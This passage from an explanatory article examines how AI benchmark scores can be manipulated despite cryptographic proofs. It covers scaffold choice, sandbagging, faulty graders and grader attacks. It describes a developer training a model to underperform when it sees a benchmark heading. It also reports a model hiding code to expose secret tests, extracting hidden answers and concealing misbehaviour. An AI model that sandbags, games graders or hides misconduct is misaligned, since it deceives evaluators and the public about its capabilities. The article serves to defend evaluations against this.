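| 150,000 | 27% | 43% | 47% |
| 500,000 | 33% | 62% | 70% |
| 1,500,000 | 34% | 70% | 83% |

A developer could honestly report any figure from 18% to 83%. In the last column, tripling the budget from 500,000 tokens added 13 points, so a larger budget would probably raise the score again. The same increase added just 1 point with the basic scaffold, because that scaffold had reached its limit. Someone who saw only the basic scaffold's results might mistakenly conclude that the model had reached its own limit.

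If the model doesn't know its token budget, the developer can fill the whole table without separate runs for each budget. The developer runs each attempt to 1,500,000 tokens, saves the files at the three earlier marks and grades all four versions. For three scaffolds, this takes 900 million tokens, nine times as many as the original test. If the model does know its budget, it may plan its work differently, so each budget needs separate runs.

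The reporting rule has to require all 12 figures. Otherwise the developer can publish whichever suits it and benefit from a lucky result. For a safety threshold, the highest figure is the natural choice, because chance will then tend to make the model look more dangerous than it is.

A developer that wants a low score could still commit to three weak scaffolds. An outside team with access to the committed model and a reason to raise its score would test the model better. In the manifest, the developer could promise such a team four weeks, a fixed amount of computing time and publication of its results. The developer would have to share what it knows about its model, because outsiders can easily miss a useful setting. OpenAI gave METR a setup guide to its own Codex scaffold for this purpose.

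Even this gives only a lower bound. To prove an upper bound, the developer would have to show that no scaffold does better. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible ten-token prompts, so nobody can try them all, and for large language models no known method of proof avoids that search.

### Models that underperform deliberately

Even with a good scaffold, a model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. A proof establishes that the committed weights produced the answers, so it is still valid if the model answers badly on purpose.

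A dishonest developer could train its model to write subtly wrong code whenever a prompt contains the heading that the benchmark puts at the top of every task. It could then commit to these weights, run the test and prove a score of 15%. Customers would receive replies from the same weights, so their proofs would also match C_W. But the model would work normally for customers and the company's own researchers, because their prompts would lack the heading.

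A model might also hold back without anyone intending it, if it learned in training to behave differently when it recognises a test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment and show substantial awareness of its situation. Song says FlashProve-Next cannot detect one form of sandbagging, in which the model strategically shortens its own reasoning.

The best evidence comes from an auditor with access to the weights and the reasoning. The auditor can try several checks:

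- Rewrite the tasks so that they look like a colleague's ordinary requests, and see whether the score rises.
- Train a copy of the model briefly on a few solved tasks of the same kind. A large jump after a handful of examples suggests that the model already had the skill.
- Compare the score with the company's own use of the model. If engineers accept most of its work on similar problems, a score of 15% needs an explanation.
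- Read the reasoning that the model wrote before it answered.

METR could read GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning and found that the model's cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour were fairly easy to spot. This reassured METR somewhat, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR credited OpenAI for not training the model against its written reasoning, since such training would encourage the model to hide its intentions. But it warned that if later models seem much better behaved, they may only have learned to avoid detection. Checking for this requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which a pre-release test doesn't provide.

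These checks can expose sandbagging, but none can prove its absence. A developer's low score therefore deserves more suspicion than a high one, no matter how good the cryptography is.

### Graders that reject correct answers

If a grader rejects a correct solution, a proof will confirm the rejection, and the run will count as a failure. SWE-bench Verified, the set of programming problems on Epoch's page, shows how common such errors can be. Each of its 500 problems comes from a bug report or request in an open-source Python project. The model has to change the code without seeing the tests, and it succeeds if the changed code passes all of them.

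OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, which OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked every fault they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 problems, or 82, had serious faults in their tests or descriptions:

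| Fault | Share of the 138 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow | 35.5% | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task never mentions |
| Tests too wide | 18.8% | The task describes one fault in a function, but the tests also check fixes for two others |
| Other | 5.1% | |

These 82 problems make up 16% of the full set. OpenAI considers them extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written, so a model that had never seen the answers would struggle to score above 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

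Some models' training data included the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the name from a later version of the software. A faulty test can therefore fail a model that solves the problem independently and pass one that has memorised the official solution.

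The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that its model often failed. This selection helps find tests that are too strict but is likely to miss tests that accept broken code, since a model would usually pass those. An auditor of the 40 secret tasks should therefore examine a random sample of passes as well as the failures.

Three experts had already reviewed each of the 1,699 candidate problems in 2024, when OpenAI chose the 500. Faults remained after that review and about 18 months of public use. Fewer people look for faults in a secret benchmark, and reviewing each of the 40 tasks six times would take 240 reviews.

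To help catch such faults, the developer could ask three engineers before the test to solve each task from the same description that the model will get, and commit to their solutions along with several deliberately broken ones. It can then prove that the grader accepts all the good solutions and rejects the broken ones. An engineer who had never heard of `get_annotation` would probably have chosen another name, and the grader would have rejected their solution, revealing the fault.

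The developer should also commit to every solution the model submits. If a grader later proves faulty, the developer can correct it and regrade the same 200 solutions without running the model again. The manifest should require the developer to publish both the original and corrected scores, and to correct errors in either direction. Otherwise, the developer could fix only the tests that lowered its score.

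### Eleven hours, 71 hours or 270

A capable model can also attack the grader. When METR measured how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, the model tried to cheat more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. On one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

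METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Too long for the tasks to measure reliably |

The three results differ by a factor of more than 20, although they come from the same attempts by the model. A developer could produce a valid proof for any of them. METR didn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. It relied partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors and hadn't reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

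The effect on the running example would be smaller but still important. If 20 of the 124 passes involved cheating, the score would be 52% if those runs counted as failures, 58% if they were excluded and 62% if they counted as successes. The manifest should define cheating, name the person or program that decides whether a run involved it, and require the developer to publish all three figures. It should also contain the exact instructions given to the model, because METR believes the wording of the task and the scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

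A program can detect some cheating automatically, for instance by recording every attempt to open a forbidden file. Finding new tricks usually requires a person to read the transcript, so closing this gap requires an auditor with access to transcripts. METR's report also shows the limits of this arrangement, since METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI had to approve the text before publication. METR says that the review didn't change its conclusions, but that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

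Undetected cheating counts as a success under all three rules. If the developer has committed to the full transcripts, a later auditor who knows about a new cheating method can search the transcripts for it and recalculate the score.
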